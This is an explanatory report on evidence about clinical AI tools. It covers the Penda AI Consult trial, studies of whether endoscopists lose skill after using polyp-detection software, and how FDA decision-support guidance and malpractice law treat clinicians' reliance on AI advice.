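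Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's care was already good enough to leave little room for improvement. This fits the low failure rate and Penda's regular audits, but it fits the 2025 results less well, since reviewers found errors in more than half of the treatment plans written without AI. It also doesn't explain the antibiotic results, because 79% of feverish patients treated without AI received antibiotics, which left plenty of room for a reduction.

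The comparison group may have benefited from AI too. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss patients, and one user in the 2025 study noticed that colleagues without the tool had started writing better notes. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so any officers who had spent weeks using AI Consult and were then assigned to work without it may have kept some of the habits they had learned. Either effect would make the tool look less useful than it is.

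Patients' reactions can also be a poor measure of care quality. In the 2025 study, patients sought care elsewhere less often after receiving an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients may have expected a prescription and felt dissatisfied without one. A tool that leads officers to withhold unnecessary antibiotics could therefore increase return visits, and some of those could count as treatment failures.

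Two weeks is also too short to measure some of the most important benefits. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared within 14 days, and the trial's follow-up calls could easily have recorded him as a success.

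## Colonoscopy: whether skill declines after AI is introduced

In colonoscopy, researchers have compared doctors' unaided work before and after they began using AI, whereas nobody tested Penda's clinical officers with AI Consult switched off. A 2025 Polish study reported that experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after they had begun using it on other patients. Studies from Norway and Japan have since found no such decline.

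### A box on the live video

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for polyps. Many polyps are harmless, but those called adenomas can turn into cancer, so she removes them.

Detection software analyses the video during the colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Some systems also make a sound. The endoscopist then decides whether it is a polyp or a false alarm, such as an odd reflection on normal tissue. The box isn't linked to a guideline or to diagnostic criteria. It can appear before she has noticed the polyp herself, so the arrangement is effectively AI-first.

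The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. The share of all adenomas that she finds can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many she missed. The detection rate also depends on her patients, since older people and men have more adenomas. Still, a higher rate is associated with fewer cases of bowel cancer later.

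Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Results from routine practice are weaker. At Zhou's hospital, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it, and the endoscopy unit did not keep the software. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps with AI. Removing these polyps does not prevent cancer. The paper also notes that long-term studies of cancer deaths are still lacking.

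### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 for a trial in which it was switched on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to it.

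| | Before AI | After AI, software off | After AI, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The study measured how endoscopists worked without AI while it was part of their routine and they were still using it on other days. The centres never withdrew the software, although Fortune (2025) reported that the endoscopists had their AI tools taken away, and the researchers later wrote of AI "withdrawal".

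Budzyń and colleagues argue that their result casts doubt on earlier trials. If using AI makes endoscopists worse when they work without it, a trial that compares days with AI to days without it will exaggerate the benefit. In Poland, AI seemed to raise the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same endoscopists had a rate of 28.4% before AI was introduced. Zhou replies that other trials can't be assumed to have this problem without checking whether the doctors in their control groups had been using AI.

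### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Examinations may have been more hurried as a result, although the endoscopists may have been no busier overall, since they had stopped screening. The researchers couldn't check whether examinations were more hurried because they had no record of how long each inspection took.

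The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it, and age matters more. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The statistical adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so it treated a 61-year-old and an 85-year-old as the same. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients in each period.

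Detection with the software on was also below the old unaided rate of 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. If the patients had been similar and the software had worked as it did in trials, detection should have risen above that rate. The endoscopists may have become so much less careful that the software couldn't make up for it, or patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without the software.

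The fall in detection varied greatly between centres. Detection fell from 39.7% to about 28% at the centre with the highest initial rate, but barely changed at the centre with the lowest. The researchers suggest regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That can explain why detection fell furthest at the centre that started highest, but it explains the overall fall only if the first three months were unusually good across all four centres combined. Across the other three centres, detection fell by 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error, on a simple calculation, from a 9.5-point fall to a 0.6-point rise.

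Using dates to decide when the AI was on should have stopped doctors from choosing which patients got it. But Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether every unaided patient in the second period was randomly assigned. The endoscopists also knew when the AI was off, and some may have been less careful on those days without having lost any skill.

The fall may not have involved the most dangerous growths. Endoscopists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after.

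In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. That is too strong for a before-and-after comparison made while so much else was changing. Sánchez treats evidence from such designs as a signal that needs testing, and the researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating. The study lacked a comparison group of Polish centres without AI. Those centres would have gone through the same suspension of screening, so their detection rates would have shown how much of the fall was unrelated to AI.

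### Norway: before, during and after

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

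The Norwegian researchers used a different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists clearly found more with AI. Afterwards their rate seemed to stay somewhat higher than at the start, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which these endoscopists found fewer polyps. After adjustment, the difference almost disappeared. The experienced group didn't change significantly in any phase. The margin of error on their adjusted odds runs from 24% lower after AI to 12% higher. At least on this measure, this excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but not a smaller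 one.

The measure could have missed the kind of decline the Polish study reported. It excludes polyps under 5 mm, and the stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland suggests that the endoscopists there mostly missed less serious ones. It also relies on the endoscopist's own estimate of polyp size, with no laboratory test to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma.

Four of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 420 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the group's result comes mainly from them. The other three did only 14, 17 and 25. Differences between endoscopists were also much larger than any average effect. Before AI, one experienced endoscopist found a polyp in 11.6% of colonoscopies and another in 37.3%. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 endoscopists got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

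The time between phases is also a problem, especially for the inexperienced group. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and doctors early in their careers should improve over that period anyway. The lack of change is therefore what we might see if AI had held back their learning.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if the loss of skill is temporary and disappears once the AI is removed. Their last phase lasted for months, so the average could hide a brief dip at its start. But a hospital that buys the software will normally keep it, so the Polish study's arrangement is closer to the situations that matter, in which the AI fails for a day or the endoscopist also works somewhere without it.

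### Japan: three years with AI in half the rooms

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had detection software, so the endoscopists kept working both with and without it, as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked each group's results with a running total, which shows whether performance rises or falls over time.

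Unaided detection didn't decline. In the rooms without AI, it improved among endoscopists whose adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was introduced, and didn't change significantly among those who had started below 25%. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software and that the study excluded beginners. It also contrasts the result with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", although all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced.

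The Japanese study, like the Norwegian one, doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. Endoscopists may improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI. It is good evidence against a steady loss of skill at that hospital, but it can't show whether the endoscopists would have improved more without the software.

In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), researchers in Oxford accept that detection held up but dispute how much this matters. In the Japanese data, endoscopists found more of the larger adenomas without AI than with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The researchers suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with tiny, unimportant polyps. If so, the adenoma detection rate could stay high while patients become less safe.

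The letter argues that such consistent differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But patients were not randomly assigned to the rooms, so the patients themselves may have differed. Invasive cancers are often large and obvious, and it is hard to believe that boxes around small polyps made endoscopists miss half of them. Zhou cites 22 randomised trials, with more than 19,000 patients, in which endoscopists instead found advanced growths or cancer slightly more often with AI (12.7% against 11.5%). The letter's doubt about the measure still stands, because most studies of deskilling in colonoscopy count patients with any adenoma or polyp, regardless of how dangerous it is.

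### Canada: learning from the AI's feedback

AI might also improve doctors' own skill by giving them constant feedback. In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in endoscopists using software that classifies polyps instead of finding them. The endoscopist judges a polyp's type from its appearance, and the laboratory later determines the actual type. The conference abstract covers 30 endoscopists at one Montreal centre and 2,855 polyps over four and a half years.

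The odds of a correct judgement rose by 3.4% a month with AI (about 49% a year, compounded). Without AI, they rose by 1.1% a month, which could be due to chance. Oleksiw and colleagues conclude that AI may help endoscopists gain skill, but the improvement they found was in judgements made with AI, so the endoscopists may have learned to use the software better or followed it more often. Unaided judgements are a better test of skill, and they didn't clearly improve. They didn't get worse either, but 12 of the 30 endoscopists had no AI-assisted cases in the study, so the unaided results come partly from people who may never have used the software.

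### Do endoscopists search less widely?

The leading explanation for a loss of skill is that endoscopists start waiting for the software to draw a box around a possible polyp instead of searching the whole screen. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of 21 people with varying experience as they watched 29 colonoscopy videos, once with and once without detection software.

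With the software, participants' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen, and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. The software spotted polyps faster than people did, but people reacted no faster with its help. Troya and colleagues name deskilling as a possible consequence, but they measured eye movements only while participants watched the videos with and without the boxes. They did not test whether months of using the software change how someone searches when it is off.

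Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. An endoscopist who always has AI on may relax in the same way, and the habit may persist on days without it. This would reduce effort more than ability, and might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

A narrower search matters more in colonoscopy than in reading a scan, because the endoscopist also steers the camera, and the software can't mark a polyp behind a fold she never looked behind. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a randomised trial, supports the idea that looking more widely helps. It tested a system that follows an endoscopist's eyes and directs her attention to the edges of the screen. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with the system and 39.2% without it, with almost no extra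 inspection time. However, the 18 endoscopists knew when they were using the system, and it didn't increase their detection of advanced adenomas.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable account, which they call "skill reallocation". If software reliably watches for polyps, endoscopists can practise that less and give more attention to exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about what they find. This is harmless as long as they can still manage when the software fails. They say the Polish study shows it is already happening, but nobody in that study measured what the endoscopists paid attention to. If they had been putting the freed attention to good use, detection with AI should have been better than before its introduction, and it wasn't.

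### Trainees who never learn, or learn the wrong thing

A trainee who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that an experienced endoscopist already has, which researchers call never-skilling. In mis-skilling, the trainee learns the AI's errors, such as mistaking odd light reflections for polyps. The studies of experienced endoscopists provide little evidence about either danger, and even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before using the software.

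*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing for never-skilling. It compares the later independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without, and reports better results for those trained with AI. This is encouraging, but with only six people, the AI-trained group may have had more talented members or better teachers.

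Detection rates measured with the AI on can't show whether unassisted skill has declined. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees had a detection rate of 51.5% with AI and 27.2% without it. The sample was small, but with a gap that large, a supervisor who saw only the assisted rate would find it hard to tell how much a trainee had learned.

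Direct evidence from other specialties is scarce. Sánchez looked for studies from any specialty that tested doctors without AI after they had used it, but relies on the Polish study alone for evidence of lost skill. The experiments described earlier, with radiology residents and medical students, measured how AI affected their answers at the time but didn't test them later without it.

The nearest evidence for mis-skilling is the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, in which most physicians still believed meaningless AI labels after seeing every patient's result. Researchers could look for mis-skilling in colonoscopy by turning the software off and checking whether people who have used it for months mistake normal tissue for polyps more often.

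### Safeguards that nobody has tested

The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the software turned off. In another letter published alongside theirs, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest such sessions for trainees, along with formal competence tests and extra teaching on flat, easily missed polyps.

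The Polish and Japanese studies give some idea of whether regular work without AI preserves skill. After the software arrived, the Polish endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If they really lost skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. In Japan, where half the rooms had no software, unaided detection didn't decline over three years. Neither study tested deliberate practice with feedback, which might preserve skill better than ordinary work without AI.

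Switching the software off can also harm the patients examined that day. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, endoscopists working without it would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients. If AI adds nothing, as at Zhou's hospital, switching it off does not harm patients, but there is little reason to have it.

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's training curriculum in six statements. Endoscopists should be competent in standard procedures before using AI, understand how it works, and train on approved systems. They should know about automation bias and the opposite tendency to reject good advice, and should not rely exclusively on AI. Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma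 detection rate before, during and after introducing AI. If performance suffers, they can consider removing the software, and a period without it might show how well endoscopists perform alone.

Between 90% and 99% of the experts who voted agreed with each statement, but the statements are based on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies to grade. Mori and colleagues say that no study has tested training in how to work with AI, in endoscopy or elsewhere. They also make no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics, the choice that matters most for never-skilling.

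Monitoring for a decline requires many procedures. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately, since a combined figure could hide a decline. By a standard formula, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before AI is introduced and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after. With 34 procedures, the margin of error on one endoscopist's rate is about 15 percentage points either way, so a hospital could notice a decline across a large department but would be unlikely to identify which endoscopists need help.

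Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Researchers could also test whether regular practice without AI protects skill by randomly assigning some AI users to such practice and others to use AI all the time, then having both groups work unaided on similar patients.

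## United States device law and liability: the duty to check the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, polyp detection software counts as a medical device because it analyses images, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to get clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives written advice from device regulation, partly on the assumption that a clinician can check the basis of each recommendation and won't simply follow it.

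### The four conditions

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the conditions. Software has to meet all four to fall outside the definition of a device:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical practice guideline.
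3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient.

The fourth condition concerns the developer's intent. A developer doesn't have to show that clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests.

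The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Most of the other information can go in the labelling, the documents that come with the product. A hospital might read these when it buys the software, but a doctor may never open them during a consultation.

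The law also lets the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The guidance isn't binding, but it describes which software the FDA means to regulate. In the previous version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA interpreted the third condition narrowly. Software could offer a list of options, but giving a single diagnosis, a single treatment or a risk score counted as directing the clinician instead of supporting her. The FDA thought a single answer would increase automation bias, making a clinician more likely to accept it without considering other information.

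Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate's health committee, objected in a letter (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He accused the FDA of ignoring Congress and asked what evidence it had on automation bias. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, points out that the new version still cites only one article to support this concern, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. The experiments with radiologists would have been much better evidence.

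The FDA issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Commissioner Martin Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). They add that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
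|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a single diagnosis or treatment | Regulated | Left alone if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Software gives a risk score | Regulated | Left alone in some cases, such as a long-term risk of heart disease |
| Patient information the software may use | The kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
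| Software supports urgent decisions | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth condition |

Cooley describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially outside the device definition, but under the guidance it still fails the third condition, so it isn't exempt. The FDA has said only that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software, and it could change that policy without a new law.

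This leniency applies only to software that meets the other three conditions, so it matters that urgency now counts under the fourth. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed this change in a presentation for the FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack can benefit from the leniency, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't.

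The FDA also dropped its warning that single answers encourage automation bias. Both versions of the guidance treat lists as meeting the third condition, but the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues casts doubt on whether a list protects clinicians better than a single answer.

### How citing a guideline helps software qualify

Guidelines help a developer meet two of the conditions, because they count as medical information under the second and give the clinician something she can read herself under the fourth. The FDA recommends identifying a guideline by its date or version and showing how the patient's details match its criteria. A visible date would make outdated advice easier to notice.

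Suppose the doctor of the 71-year-old woman with the cough uses software that reads her age, symptoms, blood results and the radiologist's written report on her X-ray. It lists possible tests and treatments from a national pneumonia guideline, with the edition and a link to each passage. For each option, it shows which of her findings match the guideline's criteria, and it warns that her record has no recent kidney test. Its makers intend it for routine appointments and describe how they tested it.

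This software would probably qualify. The FDA says a similar list of options for adults with pneumonia symptoms can meet the first three conditions. It also gives an example that meets the fourth, a tool for kidney failure that identifies its guidelines, matches them to the patient and reports missing data. Even if the software qualifies, its advice could be wrong for this patient, who may have heart failure instead.

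The FDA gives an example of software that it would regulate as a device because it fails the fourth condition alone. The software reads a woman's medical record, including the written report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the decision isn't urgent. But the doctor can't see which parts of the record the software used or which mattered most. The doctor also doesn't know how the training and test cases differed in breast density, ethnicity or hospital, and so can't judge whether the results apply to their patients.

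Large language models are harder to classify. A chatbot can show the guideline passage it retrieved, but the passage may not support the answer, as Wu and colleagues found with many citations. It is also unclear how much a developer has to reveal about the model's reasoning. The 2022 guidance recommended a summary of the software's "logic or methods". The 2026 version recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic, and mentions AI only in a list of possible approaches. Evans and Ossorio had already asked in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) whether software can provide an explanation a doctor can understand.

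### Images and urgent decisions

Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition, no matter how well its results are explained. A commercial program that checks a photograph of a mole for white lines and applies published criteria for melanoma would therefore be a device, as would a tool that counts dividing cells on a slide of a brain tumour.

However, software can use what a clinician has written about an image. The FDA gives a report of a BI-RADS category 4 lesion as an example of medical information. So a program can recommend follow-up based on a category the radiologist assigned, but it is a device if it works out the category from the mammogram. Similarly, the FDA treats a blood pressure reading from an appointment as medical information, but hourly oxygen readings as a pattern.

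The FDA also treats sepsis alerts as devices, reasoning that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that time pressure makes automation bias worse. This seems right for a doctor who has to decide about antibiotics within an hour. But regulation doesn't guarantee strong evidence, since the FDA cleared the TREWS sepsis system this year even though the system's best-known study did not assign patients at random.

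### Does a clinician who can check actually check?

The exemption makes sense only if clinicians review the recommendations they receive, and the experiments give reason to doubt that they do so reliably. Physicians spent less time considering advice that came with a box on the X-ray, and some ADIS users accepted a wrong suggestion that the child's record contradicted. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* reports that, in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when they had heat maps.

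Clinicians did sometimes catch mistakes. A physician refused to start a thyroid hormone before the blood results were back, and pathologists noticed when xPath had counted the wrong cells. In both cases they could compare the advice with something specific about the patient. This suggests that the fourth condition works better when the basis of a recommendation is a test result or a visible finding. A description of how developers trained and tested the software is less useful when judging a particular recommendation, because a doctor can learn from it that the software is right 85% of the time, but not whether it is wrong about this patient.

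The FDA could test the assumption by asking developers to include wrong recommendations in their usability tests. One group of clinicians would see the recommendations with the information that is supposed to make review possible, and another would see them without it. If both groups accepted the wrong recommendations equally often, the information would have given no practical protection.

### The costs of regulating everything

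A clinician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation is only one of four conditions for exempting software from FDA device regulation. Software that analyzes images, issues urgent alerts or advises patients remains regulated even if the clinician or patient can see the reasons for its output. The FDA therefore keeps authority over many of the tools that could do the most harm.

Extending regulation to every reference tool would also have drawbacks. Exempt software can include warnings about drug allergies, alerts about duplicate tests and reminders that a patient with diabetes is due for a blood test. Cassidy noted in the letter that many small practices have built their own tools and may never have dealt with the FDA. The hospital federation FAH (2020) argued that Congress passed the exemption to prevent over-regulation of fast-changing technology. If a practice switched off its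 allergy warnings because it couldn't afford the regulatory work, patients could be worse off.

This argument is strongest for simple tools. A doctor can confirm an allergy by looking at one line of the record, but a complete treatment plan contains many separate decisions, and omissions are much harder to notice. One of the FDA's examples of software it would not regulate creates a treatment plan, possibly including medicines, for patients with cognitive impairment. The FDA expects a professional to review, revise and finalise the plan, so much depends on how careful that review is.

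### Guidelines and the standard of care

Device law covers the software, while malpractice law determines whether a patient can win damages from the doctor who used it. The patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the legal standard and caused harm. Courts have traditionally based that standard on customary practice, meaning the methods that the doctor's branch of the profession generally accepts. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) describes a rule that jurors must learn the standard from expert witnesses rather than guess.

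In 2024, the American Law Institute, a private legal organisation, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Restatements summarise the law and recommend how courts should apply it, but courts don't have to follow them. This one defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, as quoted in epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). Customary practice still influences the standard but no longer determines it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. A jury could therefore decide that a common practice has become outdated.

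The restatement also gives guidelines a larger role. It embraces evidence-based guidelines but leaves open what to do about their uneven quality, according to the abstract of a JAMA article by Daniel Aaron and colleagues, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). Aaron and colleagues expect states to adopt the restatement's recommendations at different times and to different degrees, and warn that many courts will continue for now to rely heavily on prevailing practice.

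A guideline citation next to AI advice could help either side in court. A doctor who followed the advice could cite the guideline as evidence that her decision was reasonable. If she rejected the advice and the patient came to harm, the patient's lawyer could argue that the recommendation had been on her screen. She would then need a good reason for rejecting it, such as the patient already struggling to take existing medicines. That reason would be much easier to defend if she had written it in the record at the time.

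### Is it safest to use AI only for confirmation?

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm standard practice. A doctor who gives standard care is usually protected even if the patient does badly. If she follows AI advice to depart from it and the patient is harmed, she may be liable. So it is legally safest for the doctor to follow the AI's advice only when it matches standard care.

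AI can still help by reminding a doctor of a standard test she has forgotten. But patients would lose the benefit of advice that is better than current practice. The restatement could weaken the incentive over time, since juries would be freer to decide that standard practice wasn't good enough.

Experiments with mock jurors support only half of the argument. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, they did not judge her similarly more favourably for rejecting it. Participants seemed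 to consider both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI.

Radiologists may face even more pressure to agree. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful AI marks, which could lead to more unnecessary scans and biopsies.

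Participants in these experiments read short descriptions and gave individual verdicts. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case, so the results can't predict how a trial would end. Even so, a doctor who fears a lawsuit may give the AI's advice more weight than the evidence justifies, although the Cures Act exempts software on the understanding that she will use her own judgement.

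### The European rule on automation bias

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias more directly, by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can remain aware of it. This duty applies to regulated systems, whereas the American condition determines which software escapes device regulation. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

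Awareness may not be enough, however, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.
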